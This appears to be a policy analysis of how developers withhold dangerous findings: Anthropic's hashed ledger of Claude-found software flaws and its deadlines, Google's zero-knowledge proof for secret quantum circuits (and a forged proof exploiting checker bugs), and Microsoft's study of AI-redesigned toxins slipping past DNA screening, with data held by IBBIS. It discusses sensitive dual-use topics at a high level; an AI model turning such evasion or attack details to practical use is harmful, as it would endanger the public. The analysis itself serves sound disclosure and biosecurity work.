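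### Edits, withdrawals and gaps

Anthropic promises never to remove a hash. If it retracts a finding before revealing it, the hash stays on the ledger, struck through and marked as withdrawn. This partly addresses the trick of making many commitments and quietly dropping the bad ones, because readers can see each withdrawal. Anthropic has also published updates that make it look less productive. In November it found that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its other findings, and three of its headline totals were lower than in October.

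However, outsiders can't see what a withdrawn entry said. When Anthropic edits a finding, it creates a new entry with a new hash and withdraws the old one. If Claude rated a flaw critical and Anthropic later disagreed, it could withdraw that entry and seal another with a rating of medium. Outsiders would never learn the first rating. They would see a struck-through hash and a new hash with nothing to connect them, just as they would if Anthropic had corrected a typo. Publishing the old document with the new one, once the flaw is public, would let readers tell a changed rating from a corrected typo.

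Something of this kind may have happened to a flaw in the publishing software Ghost. In June, Garrity found it on the ledger as ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR. In November, Anthropic listed the same flaw as ANT-2026-69D8H6RP. The identifier is one of the sealed fields, so the new entry must have a different hash. Anthropic may simply have merged two duplicates. Under its rules, the old entry should still be on the full ledger, marked.

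Anthropic can withdraw a report after revealing it. There are good reasons to do this, for example if the report turns out to describe a second flaw that has no patch. The hash and identifiers stay public, but Anthropic removes the report and the JSON document, and nobody can repeat the check without the document. Downloading the document straight away lets a reader check the entry later even if Anthropic withdraws the report.

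The ledger is not a complete list of what Anthropic has found. Anthropic decides what goes into it, and a finding without an entry leaves no trace. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 through them, which leaves 4,147. If every reported finding has an entry, at most 2,262 entries remain for the others, so at least 1,885 confirmed findings appear to have no entry of their own. Many of these may be unimportant, because Anthropic's count of confirmed findings includes bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

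Anthropic also keeps the ledger itself, so outsiders have to notice any removal to hold it to its promise never to remove a hash. It makes this easier by publishing a checksum with each dated version of the dashboard (the version of 2 November was revision 40). Because the checksum is a hash of the machine-readable record behind the page, an outsider who saved it could later detect a change to any figure in the record. Coopersmith's email of 23 May, held in a public archive that Anthropic doesn't control, preserves the launch totals. If he had added a hash of the whole ledger, every entry on it would have had an independent timestamp. Anthropic could get such timestamps itself by sending each checksum to a timestamping service.

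### When the entries fall due

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets the rules for opening a sealed entry. The usual deadline is 90 days, which can be extended by 14. For a critical flaw that attackers are already exploiting, the target for a fix is 7 days, which can be extended by another 7. If a maintainer has not replied within 30 days, Anthropic tries to bring in an outside coordinator and publishes when the deadline passes.

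The policy's two rules about patches, which Garrity regarded as contradictory, can be reconciled. The promise to share details as soon as a patch appears may apply to a brief notice, and the 45-day wait, which gives users time to install the fix, may apply to the full report. This would also explain the 135-day limit in April as a patch on day 90 plus the 45-day wait. But Anthropic publishes the report on the day it names the project, so a reader of a sealed entry still doesn't know which rule applies.

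Garrity checked the ledger against these deadlines in June, nearly three weeks after it opened. Anthropic had revealed 27 findings, all in its first batch. Ten sealed findings had already passed the 90-day mark, and another 168 would reach it within 30 days. He said the next month would be the real test of whether Anthropic followed its own policy. His employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data and advertises it at the end of the article, so he had a commercial reason to point out gaps in a free source. But his figures came from a public page, and he acknowledged that the ledger was a meaningful first step.

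One of Garrity's complaints doesn't fit the ledger's dates. He wrote that the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw was missing and that Anthropic had added nothing since launch. Anthropic's ledger says that flaw, the Botan flaw and the other FreeBSD entry were all revealed on 2 June, which should have been before he wrote. Either he was looking at an old copy of the page, or the reveal dates, like the commitment dates, can be earlier than the day the public could see the entry. A copy of the ledger from the first half of June would settle this.

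The drawing flaw in LibreOffice probably belongs to Garrity's group of 168. Anthropic sent the report on 9 April, so the 90 days ended on 8 July. Anthropic opened the entry on 17 August, 40 days late by the 90-day rule, or 64 days late if it was due 45 days after the patch. The delay hardly mattered to users, because LibreOffice had already described the flaw on 15 June. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QXNF2N9K · rocketchat/rocket.chat* (2026), about a flaw in a messaging program, falls just outside Garrity's group. Anthropic opened that entry on 17 August too, 24 days after its 90-day mark.

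| Flaw | Report sent | Patched | Entry opened | Days since report | Days since patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 8 May | 15 April | 20 May | 12 | 35 |
| FreeBSD, 17-year-old flaw | 19 March | 25 March | 2 June | 75 | 69 |
| LibreOffice, formula | 7 May | 14 June | 8 July | 62 | 24 |
| LibreOffice, drawing import | 9 April | 30 April | 17 August | 130 | 109 |
| Rocket.Chat | 25 April | 10 June | 17 August | 114 | 68 |

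No single rule would have predicted the opening dates in these five cases, though they are not a random sample. The wait between patch and opening ranges from 24 to 109 days. Some of the variation probably comes from Anthropic opening entries in batches.

Most of the 178 findings that worried Garrity are harder to trace. Anthropic's headline figures don't include the number of opened entries, but its November lists of public advisories name 98 different findings. If those include the 27 that were open in June, about 71 are new. Even if all 71 came from Garrity's group, more than 100 of his 178 findings are not on the lists. Anthropic may have opened some of those without a public advisory, withdrawn some, or marked some as duplicates. The rest were still sealed months after the 90-day mark.

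The backlog has grown since then. All 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by launch had passed 90 days by 20 August and 135 days by 4 October. Some turned out to be duplicates, and others may have been false alarms. Still, 98 is far fewer than 1,596, and it would take a very large number of entries opened without an advisory to close the gap.

Anthropic was probably right to keep many entries sealed past their deadlines. Security researchers set deadlines mainly to pressure companies that would otherwise ignore a flaw. But many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and Anthropic admits that they are receiving far more reports than before. By November they had patched about one in eight of the flaws it had reported. There were too few maintainers to keep up, and publishing the details of a thousand or more unpatched flaws would have put users at risk.

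Anthropic's policy is to communicate changes to deadlines and the reasons for them "as appropriate", and a sealed entry on the ledger shows neither a deadline nor an extension. It also doesn't show when Anthropic sent the report, so Garrity presumably had to treat the commitment date as the starting point. As a result, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic is holding back an entry to protect users or has forgotten it. Adding a due date to each sealed entry, with a short reason whenever the date moves, would fix this without helping an attacker.

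### Announcing flaws without hashes

Two established programmes already publish such dates without relying on a hash. The Zero Day Initiative, owned by the security company Trend Micro, buys reports of flaws from independent researchers and passes them to the vendors responsible. While the details of a flaw are still secret, the Initiative includes it on a public list of upcoming advisories with the vendor's name, a severity score, the date of the report and the deadline. The vendor normally has 120 days to fix the flaw. If it doesn't, and can't give a reasonable explanation, the Initiative publishes a limited advisory with advice on reducing the risk. Since 2022 it has set shorter deadlines of 30 to 90 days for flaws that remain because an earlier patch was faulty.

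Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, began a similar practice as a trial in July 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw, it announces the vendor, the product, the report date and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. The vendor has 90 days to fix the flaw. If it does, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details; otherwise, it publishes them when the deadline expires. A vendor that expects to finish slightly late can ask for 14 extra days, which are deducted from the 30-day wait. For flaws that attackers are already using, the vendor has 7 days, with a possible 3-day extension.

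| | Public while the details are secret | Usual time limit | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ledger | Hash, commitment date, discovery date, severity | 90 days, or 45 days after a patch | 14 days, or longer in extenuating circumstances |
| Zero Day Initiative | Vendor, severity, report date, deadline | 120 days | If the vendor has a reasonable explanation |
| Project Zero | Vendor, product, report date, deadline | 90 days, plus 30 if the vendor fixes the flaw in time | 14 days if a fix is close |

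Unlike a hash, a dated notice lets users know that a product they rely on has a problem. It also lets companies that build on someone else's software know to look out for a fix, which was Project Zero's main reason for the change. The vendor could also object immediately if Project Zero announced a report it had never sent, whereas nobody can contradict a hash until it is opened.

The notice doesn't prove what the report said, though. Suppose a researcher announces a report about a web browser on 1 March, and the report describes a bug that merely crashes the program. In May the vendor discovers that the same bug lets an attacker take control, and patches it. The researcher could then publish a much more impressive account and claim to have known all this in March. The vendor has the original report and could object, but it might not want to argue publicly about how bad its own flaw was.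 If the March notice had included a hash of the report, anyone could check the researcher's story.

A hash also works when there is no witness, or when naming one would be dangerous. Anthropic can commit to a finding before telling the maintainer and without naming the project. Withholding the name matters more for a small library with one maintainer than for a web browser, because people already assume that browsers have undiscovered flaws. If Anthropic announced that Claude had found a critical flaw in a particular small library, attackers would know where to point their own AI tools and might find it within a few days.

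This objection is weak for large vendors, and Anthropic could publish the vendor's name, the report date, the deadline and the hash together. For small projects, it could leave out the name and publish the rest.

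## Google's withheld quantum circuits

A hash or a dated notice does not let outsiders check a finding while it is secret. When Google Quantum AI withheld an improved attack method in March 2026, it tried to solve this problem by publishing a zero-knowledge proof, which let anyone check the central part of its claim immediately.

The finding is about cryptography rather than AI capabilities. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much ordinary internet traffic. Each user has a private key and a public key computed from it, and the system is secure only while nobody can compute the private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could do this with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, but no such computer exists yet.

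Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, reported that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would take at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is a reliable unit of quantum memory built from hundreds of error-prone physical qubits. A Toffoli gate is a resource-intensive basic operation, and the number of these gates largely determines how long the attack takes. The best earlier design with a comparable gate count needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many logical qubits. Babbush and colleagues estimated that the new attack could run in minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, a nearly 20-fold reduction.

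### Why Google withheld the circuits

Google's group had published its earlier attacks on RSA, another widely used system, in full. This time there was "pushback on the wisdom of publishing", Gidney (2026) writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*. Gidney, a co-author of the paper, had found the improvement about a year before writing this. He does not say who objected, but he describes the zero-knowledge proof as the compromise.

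The paper argues that defenders need to know how many quantum computing resources an attack would require, but not how the attack is designed. People who overestimate the requirement may delay moving to post-quantum cryptography (methods designed to resist quantum computers). But an estimate without evidence could also do harm, because cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence, which an unfounded warning could damage.

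Google also contacted the US government before publishing. The company's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026), says only that Google "engaged with the U.S. government". It doesn't name an agency or say whether officials saw the circuits, asked Google to withhold them, or just received advance notice. U.Today's *Google Warns Quantum Computers Threaten Crypto* quotes another co-author, Justin Drake, as telling the industry to assume that the best algorithms will be censored from now on. He listed government pressure as one possible reason, alongside moral and commercial ones. His prediction was about future work and is not evidence that the government pressed Google in this case.

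### What the proof adds to a hash

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. When the proof is about a computation, the statement is that the prover ran a given program on a given input and got a given output, according to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026). The input can stay secret. In *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, Trail of Bits, a security firm that later attacked Google's proof, gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. The proof shows that they add up to 5, but not whether they are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

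Unlike a hash, a zero-knowledge proof can show that a secret object passes a public test.

Google withheld quantum circuits, which are lists of operations for a quantum computer to carry out. Its public test was a program that reads a circuit, counts its qubits and gates, simulates it on 9,024 inputs and checks every answer. Ordinary computers can't simulate most large quantum circuits, but they can simulate Google's because it built them from a restricted set of operations. Google ran the program inside SP1, software from the company Succinct that can produce a proof for almost any program.

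The circuits perform one step of Shor's algorithm, called point addition, which accounts for most of the cost. Google proved that it had one circuit for this step with at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and another with at most 1,425 and 2.1 million. The headline figures follow from these. The algorithm works through the key in blocks of 16 bits and needs 28 point additions, each with three table lookups that cost 2^16 gates apiece. If T is the number of gates in one point addition, the total is

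28 × (T + 3 × 2^16).

This comes to about 81 million gates for the first circuit and 64 million for the second, both within the published limits. The blocks also require 16 extra qubits.

A dishonest developer could pick test inputs that its circuit happens to get right. To prevent this, Google's program generates the inputs from the circuit itself, so any change to the circuit produces a new set. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1 percent of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability of at most 0.99^9024, or about 2^-130, so it would be hopeless to keep making small changes to a bad circuit and trying again. Shor's algorithm tolerates occasional errors, so a circuit that is right 99 percent of the time is good enough.

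### One circuit, but no opening date

Google's zero-knowledge proof committed Google to a specific circuit, because the program also computed the circuit's SHA-256 hash and included it in the public output. Without the hash, the proof would have shown only that Google had a suitable circuit.

However, both hashes changed when Google revised the paper in April. Babbush and colleagues say the circuits are the same, but the program originally hashed its own internal representation of each circuit and now hashes the circuit file directly. Someone with the circuits could confirm this by computing both versions of the hash, but the public has to trust Google. Google could have shown that the circuits were unchanged with one more proof, from a program that reads a single circuit and outputs its old and new hashes.

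The dates of Babbush and colleagues' paper are better documented than those of Anthropic's April hashes. The Cryptology ePrint Archive, which Google does not run, recorded receiving the paper on 30 March and a revision on 15 April.

Google's announcement gives no date or condition for publishing the circuits, and neither do the parts of the paper that explain the disclosure decision and the proof. The paper compares Google's approach to a disclosure window, which can run longer when a flaw is hard to fix but eventually ends. Google has a 2029 timeline for the move to post-quantum cryptography and could have promised to publish the circuits then, or at least to review the decision to withhold them.

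### What readers still had to trust

The proof covers point addition but not the complete attack. Symbolic Software, a firm of cryptographers, pointed out in early April in *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* that the proof would not catch an error elsewhere in the algorithm. The firm's list of such places wrongly includes modular inversion, which is part of point addition and is covered by Google's simulation. The general point is correct, though the steps that link point addition to the full attack are standard and other researchers had already published them.

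Readers have to take the running time much more on trust. Babbush and colleagues assume that the machine's control system reacts in 10 microseconds and that each Toffoli gate takes 50 percent longer than that. Seventy million gates then take about 18 minutes. An attacker can do half the work before seeing the victim's public key, which leaves 9 minutes. Bitcoin takes 10 minutes on average to add a block of transactions to its record, so the attacker could steal a payment before it becomes final. If the reaction time were 100 microseconds, the attacker would need nearly an hour and a half after seeing the key, and most payments would be safe from interception.

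The estimate of 500,000 physical qubits also assumes a particular chip layout and about one error per thousand operations. Symbolic Software noted that engineers had achieved such error rates only on small systems. A proof about a circuit could not show whether they can achieve them on a large one.

The proof will also become less reliable with time. The proof system uses elliptic curves, so a quantum computer powerful enough to carry out the attack could also forge the proof, as Babbush and colleagues acknowledge. A copy reliably dated to before such computers existed would still be good evidence.

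Symbolic Software worried that less careful developers would copy Google in asking people to act on claims they could not fully audit. Although the company was sceptical and the circuits stayed secret, Google's warning persuaded it to advise clients to use post-quantum cryptography in every new system. It reasoned that moving too early wastes some effort, while moving too late could expose secrets permanently.

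### The forged proof

On 2 April, in the NIST mailing list thread *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), the consultant Marin Ivezic wrote that the proof was arguably a stronger check than peer review for this type of claim. On 17 April, Trail of Bits published a forged proof of a circuit that seemed better than both of Google's, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's original software accepted the proof as valid.

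Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had found two bugs in Google's program. First, the program did not check that each operation in the circuit had a valid code number. Ryan used invalid numbers to make the simulator perform Toffoli gates without counting them. His circuit actually used 5,980,691 Toffoli gates. Second, the program allowed an operation to use the same qubit as both input and output. This let him erase qubits in a way that a real quantum circuit cannot, and so build much of the calculation from ordinary computer logic.

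Ryan could have claimed any number of Toffoli gates. Specialists would have been suspicious of a circuit with none, but someone trying to deceive them would have chosen a believable number, such as 1.9 million.

Ryan's proof correctly showed that Google's program had accepted a secret input, but the program should have rejected that input. He did not break the mathematics of the proof system. SP1, the software that generates the proofs, could also have bugs, and the paper on semantic gaps covers how to find bugs in software of this kind.

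Google had fixed the program by the time Trail of Bits published, and it issued new proofs for its circuits. Trail of Bits said that Google's scientific claims were unaffected. But the proof was meant to remove the need to trust the developer, and until the fix, a dishonest developer who knew about the bugs could have used them to forge a proof.

Independent experts should therefore attack the checking program before anyone relies on a proof from it. The program also has to be public. Ryan said he could find the bugs only because Google had released a well-documented simulator and instructions for generating proofs.

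### Sixty-three days

On 1 June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits that nearly matched Google's. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) reports about 1.5 percent more qubits and 6.5 to 10 percent fewer Toffoli gates than Google's. Schrottenloher released the design and code, and tested the circuits on 10,000 random inputs. He declined to discuss Google's reasons for secrecy and said he was following the earlier practice of making results fully reproducible.

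More than 100 people, with help from AI agents, then competed in an open contest called ECDSA.Fail, where a public program scored every entry. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that by 26 July the best entry's qubit count multiplied by its gate count was less than half of Google's figure. They caution that the comparison isn't exact, because the contest set a slightly easier task. They also built a version for the task that Shor's algorithm requires, and it still used fewer qubits and gates than either of Google's circuits.

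| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Forgery | 1,164 | 0 reported, 6.0 million used |
| Inria, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Inria, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Open contest, version for Shor's algorithm | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

*Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) describes an October circuit that uses 893 qubits and stays within Google's gate limit.

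Google's circuits stayed secret for 63 days, according to Ivezic's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Gidney had not expected them to stay secret through the year. Google's group had already published the key idea, a way to multiply numbers with less quantum memory, in a paper on a different algorithm. Anyone who read that paper with the new problem in mind could work out the rest, and Gidney says Schrottenloher did this.

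Most secrets don't have such a large hint already published, so 63 days may be unusually short. But Gidney gives reasons to expect the same result elsewhere. Announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Google had also published the exact number of qubits and gates to aim for. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the statement it proves, but here the statement was a useful clue. Gidney adds that criminals can learn from an announcement whom to threaten for the details. The same is true of a published hash.

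It is hard to say how long the secret would have lasted if Google had said nothing. Schrottenloher knew of Google's result and set out to match it, so his discovery was not fully independent. But Trail of Bits mentions that Luo and colleagues posted a preprint on a closely related method only days after Google's paper came out. They must have started before the announcement, so researchers were already moving in this direction.

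Bischoff concluded in the Scientific American article *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the secrecy backfired. Gidney reached a similar view, writing, "We should just publish openly." Withholding the circuits clearly failed to keep the design secret. The harm to the public was probably small, since nobody has a computer that can run the circuits, and the warning reached people two months before they could read an open version. For an attack that works on today's machines, two months of secrecy could be very useful if defenders used the time to install a fix, but a failure to keep the secret would be far more serious.

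### Rediscovery as a reason to open

Schrottenloher's work made Google's claim much more believable, but it could not open Google's commitment because his circuits are different from Google's. In September, better circuits were freely available, but Long and colleagues still described Google's as unpublished.

A protocol should require a developer to reveal a withheld finding once someone else independently publishes an equivalent result. Secrecy protects very little by then, and revealing the original lets outsiders check whether the developer had what it claimed. The reveal also shows how long withholding delayed the knowledge, which would help developers decide whether to withhold the next finding.

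Deciding whether a public result is equivalent to the sealed one is difficult. Suppose Google had promised to open its circuits when somebody met both of its published limits and passed its test. Schrottenloher's low-qubit circuit would not have qualified, because it uses 17 qubits more than the limit, although Gidney publicly congratulated him on matching Google's work. The contest's version for Shor's algorithm meets both limits and is right on about 99.8 percent of inputs, which is enough for the attack. But it would fail the test, because at that rate it would get about 17 of the 9,024 test inputs wrong, and Google's program requires a perfect score. The rule needs some tolerance, and somebody other than the developer should apply it. That person should also check whether the sealed version contains a dangerous improvement that the public one lacks.

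### Which findings suit this kind of proof

In *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat*, Succinct calls this the first use of a zero-knowledge proof to disclose a new vulnerability and expects SP1 to become essential for such disclosures. Succinct sells the technology, so its forecast deserves some caution. Its claim of a first use has some support from Babbush and colleagues, who say that earlier work seems to have tried the idea only on already known flaws.

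The method worked for Google because a program could check the claim. Point addition has exactly one right answer for each input, the simulator can compare the circuit's answer with it, and the qubits and gates are easy to count. A program can also check claims about some software attacks. Anthropic could in principle have proved that its sealed FreeBSD program gives an ordinary user full control of a simulated machine. The statement would have had to name FreeBSD, which Anthropic had already named in April. The practical obstacle is the amount of computation required, because a proof has to cover every step and simulating a whole operating system takes an enormous number of steps.

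A claim such as "this model helps novices make a pathogen" is much harder to turn into a program. The evidence would come from people attempting laboratory work, some with the model and some without it. Suppose a developer sealed the results and proved that the group with the model succeeded twice as often. The proof would show only that the arithmetic was right for the numbers in the sealed file, all of which the developer could have invented. It would not show that the participants existed, that they were novices, that the two groups had equal help from other sources, or that the tasks resembled making a pathogen.

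## Microsoft's toxin-design data, held by an outside body

Google's circuits suited a zero-knowledge proof because a program could check them, but an expert usually has to assess evidence of biological danger. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft published a study of AI-designed toxins in *Science* and gave the sensitive data and code to a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Researchers can apply to IBBIS for access, so they can test the team's claims without the details being made public.

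The study, called the Paraphrase Project, began in 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen each order, to avoid sending someone the genetic instructions for a toxin. The software mostly looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences. Horvitz asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxin so that it no longer resembled known ones but would probably still work.

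### What the screening software missed

The first test used the poison ricin. Horvitz said in a Microsoft Research podcast that thousands of redesigned versions got past the screening at two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, tried 10,000 versions of a toxin. His software caught almost none of them, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

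The team then extended the test to 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins) and generated roughly 70,000 variants. They ran these through four screening tools, before and after the tools' makers updated them. Nobody could make and test so many proteins in a laboratory, so the team used software to predict each one's shape and concentrated on the variants that seemed most likely to work. Wittmann said the old tools had varying success with this group and in some cases flagged barely anything. The updated tools caught almost all of the potentially hazardous sequences. eWeek's headline, *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, can only refer to the old tools.

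These results are about software only. The team made none of the proteins, so they do not know how many would be toxic. Natalio Krasnogor, a synthetic biologist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, pointed out that turning a design into enough working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. He said many of the designs may be impractical to make, but he still thought the risk was serious.

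Later evidence was mostly reassuring. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cite a laboratory study, using harmless proteins as stand-ins, which suggested that the design tools it tested may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and evades the updated software. They also gave the screening tools a harder test and concluded that the updated ones are effective against the design tools now in wide use, though they expect this protection to weaken as design tools improve. The case for secrecy was therefore strongest in late 2023, before the companies had updated their screening software.

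### How a journal's rejection led to the deposit

Wittmann said the major screening platforms had fixed the original problem within a week or two. The broader update took ten months of confidential work. In July 2024 the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members. Deciding what to tell everyone else took even longer, between a year and a half and nearly two years by Wittmann's estimate.

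The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full publication so that others could repeat and build on the work, while others wanted restraint. The team left sensitive details out of its first submission to *Science*, and The Tech reports that the journal rejected it as too vague to reproduce. Horvitz then came up with the deposit, which *Science* accepted. Biologists had argued over withholding results long before AI, but Horvitz writes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that, to his knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access before.

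*Science* had leverage because it could refuse to publish the claim until outsiders had some way to check it. An AI company that announces a finding on its own website doesn't need an editor's approval. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic could say that it had found thousands of severe flaws without first arranging for anyone to examine them.

The next team to find a flaw in screening software may have an easier time, because the SBRC, a broad consortium of biosecurity stakeholders, has drawn up data-sharing agreements for such cases and is setting up a standing group to coordinate them. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi describe both in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, and note that flaws in these tools tend to affect several at once. The disclosure window for one flaw therefore has to give every maker time to respond, and a leak during that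 window would expose all of them.

### Who can see the material

Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, said in the podcast that the restricted material has three tiers. The first contains the redesigned protein sequences, the second adds the record of which sequences the software caught, and the third contains the code. The team sorted the material by how much each part would help someone who wanted to do harm, beyond what they could already do with public tools. This approach also let the team publish more, and the *Science* paper contains much information that they had left out of the December 2024 preprint.

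Applicants must give their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved applicants sign a usage agreement with confidentiality terms before receiving anything. Alexanian said these requirements should not be hard to meet for someone who has a reason to use the data and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they disagree.

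Horvitz's team gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing and distributing the material permanently. They modelled it on the endowment for a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. An endowment without conditions is better than a yearly grant, because Microsoft can't use the next payment to influence a decision.

The rules also allow for declassification "when risks subside", and for other trusted organisations to take over if IBBIS can no longer do the job. In its account, Microsoft doesn't name a successor, although a handover is much easier to arrange before a custodian gets into trouble. It also doesn't give a date for reviewing the restrictions, a test for lifting them or the name of whoever decides.

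The test could be whether publication would help an attacker more than public tools already do, which the team asked at the start. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, another of the study's authors, suggested repeating the study every six months or so because design tools change quickly. Each repeat would be a good time to ask the question again. The stored sequences will probably matter less once better tools are common, but the record of what the software missed could stay sensitive for longer if some suppliers are slow to update.

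### What custody adds to a hash

The deposit lets an approved researcher test whether today's screening software catches the sequences, look for mistakes in the code, or conclude that the variants would never have worked. If Microsoft had published only a hash of the data, other scientists would have known that a file existed but could not have examined its contents. A zero-knowledge proof does not allow this kind of open-ended scrutiny either, because whoever writes the checking program decides in advance what it checks.

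The results from before the update are harder to reproduce. A researcher would need the old versions of the four screening tools, which Microsoft doesn't mention as part of the deposit. The record in the second tier shows what the old software flagged, but a researcher can't check that record without the software.

Microsoft doesn't say whether the confidentiality terms let a researcher who fails to reproduce the findings say so publicly. The agreement should explicitly allow this. Otherwise the public can't tell whether nobody has found a problem or somebody has found one and can't talk about it.

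A hash would still have been useful alongside the deposit, but Microsoft's account does not mention one. Without one, the public can't be sure that the files IBBIS hands out, or declassifies in twenty years, are the ones behind the 2025 paper. A hash would also have let a successor to IBBIS confirm that it had received the right files. *Science* could have printed a separate hash for each tier, so that a researcher with access only to the sequences could check those.

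If the team hashed the second tier's results for each sequence separately, it would need to add a nonce to each set of results before hashing it. Each of the four tools either caught the sequence or missed it, so there are only 16 possible results. Without a nonce, someone who had the sequence but no access to the second tier could try all 16 and learn which tools had missed it.

The deposit is also worth stealing, because IBBIS holds the sequences, results and code together, already sorted by how useful they would be to an attacker. Storing the tiers on separate systems would limit the damage from one break-in, but Microsoft does not describe how IBBIS protects them. Every approved request also puts a copy on another computer. If a careless user leaks the data, the confidentiality agreement gives IBBIS grounds to take action against them, but IBBIS can't undo the leak.

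### How independent is the custodian?

AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) calls IBBIS "a neutral third party". IBBIS is a separate organisation with an office in Geneva, but it has close ties to the study. Alexanian is one of the study's authors, and Microsoft provided the endowment. Her knowledge of the work probably helps IBBIS judge which requests make sense. But these ties also give IBBIS an interest in the study's reputation, which could matter if a critic applies for access. None of the study's authors should have a say in that decision. Microsoft doesn't name the committee's members, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the authors do.

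It is unclear how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has turned down, and whether anyone independent has tested the material. Wittmann and colleagues' follow-up drew on the original sequences, but twelve of its thirteen authors had worked on the Paraphrase Project, so it does not show that outsiders are using the arrangement. The team restricted its new data too, and again sent applicants to IBBIS.

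In October 2025 Alexanian said she hoped a number of people would get access, and that anyone who failed would tell IBBIS why. A yearly count of requests by tier, country and outcome, the sort of record a registrar would keep, would show whether this had happened and would not help an attacker.

### Objections to the gate

Committees that control access to data have a mixed record. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) discusses the committees that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses to protect human genetic data. These committees can take months to decide, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, obscure or meant to block research the committee dislikes. Appeals are difficult or impossible.

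IBBIS has addressed part of this by giving its reasons. But a rejected applicant can reply only to the organisation that rejected them, and Microsoft doesn't mention a deadline for decisions. An appeal to someone outside IBBIS would be fairer and would also reduce concern about its ties to the authors.

Access may also be unequal between countries. A reviewer will more easily recognise a famous American university than a small institute in a poorer country, even if the institute has a better reason to want the data. Alexanian's allowance for people without a recognisable institution helps only if the committee takes their explanations seriously. Access to the design tools raises the same difficulty. Carter and Butchello (2026) propose tiers of access to these tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, and NTI's page for an event about the framework, *AIxBio*, calls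 for a balance between security and equitable access.

Horvitz answers the objection about replication by saying that approved researchers can repeat and extend the work. This is an improvement on a paper that leaves out the evidence. Alexanian said that people who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design found the study much more convincing than earlier warnings because it included data. But replication usually works partly because anyone can try it, including people the authors would never have thought to approve. Restricting access to the deposited data removes that benefit, and so far there is no evidence of how well the smaller group of approved researchers replaces it.

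eWeek reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University thought the study's focus on software flaws could distract from states' secret weapons programmes. Some suppliers also don't screen orders at all, so a software update won't catch dangerous orders placed with them. These are reasons not to overrate the fix, but they don't count against letting experts examine the evidence for it.

### Graded access backed by law

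IBBIS can hold only what researchers choose to give it. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a compulsory system for new pathogen data, which would restrict the most dangerous kinds before AI developers can train on them. Part of their evidence is that two biological AI models did worse on virus-related tasks after their developers left viral data out of the training. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, likewise calls for limits on a narrow set of pathogen data.

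Bloomfield and colleagues divide data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from it:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which is most biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
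| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the specific use |
| 4 | Variants with enhanced traits, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

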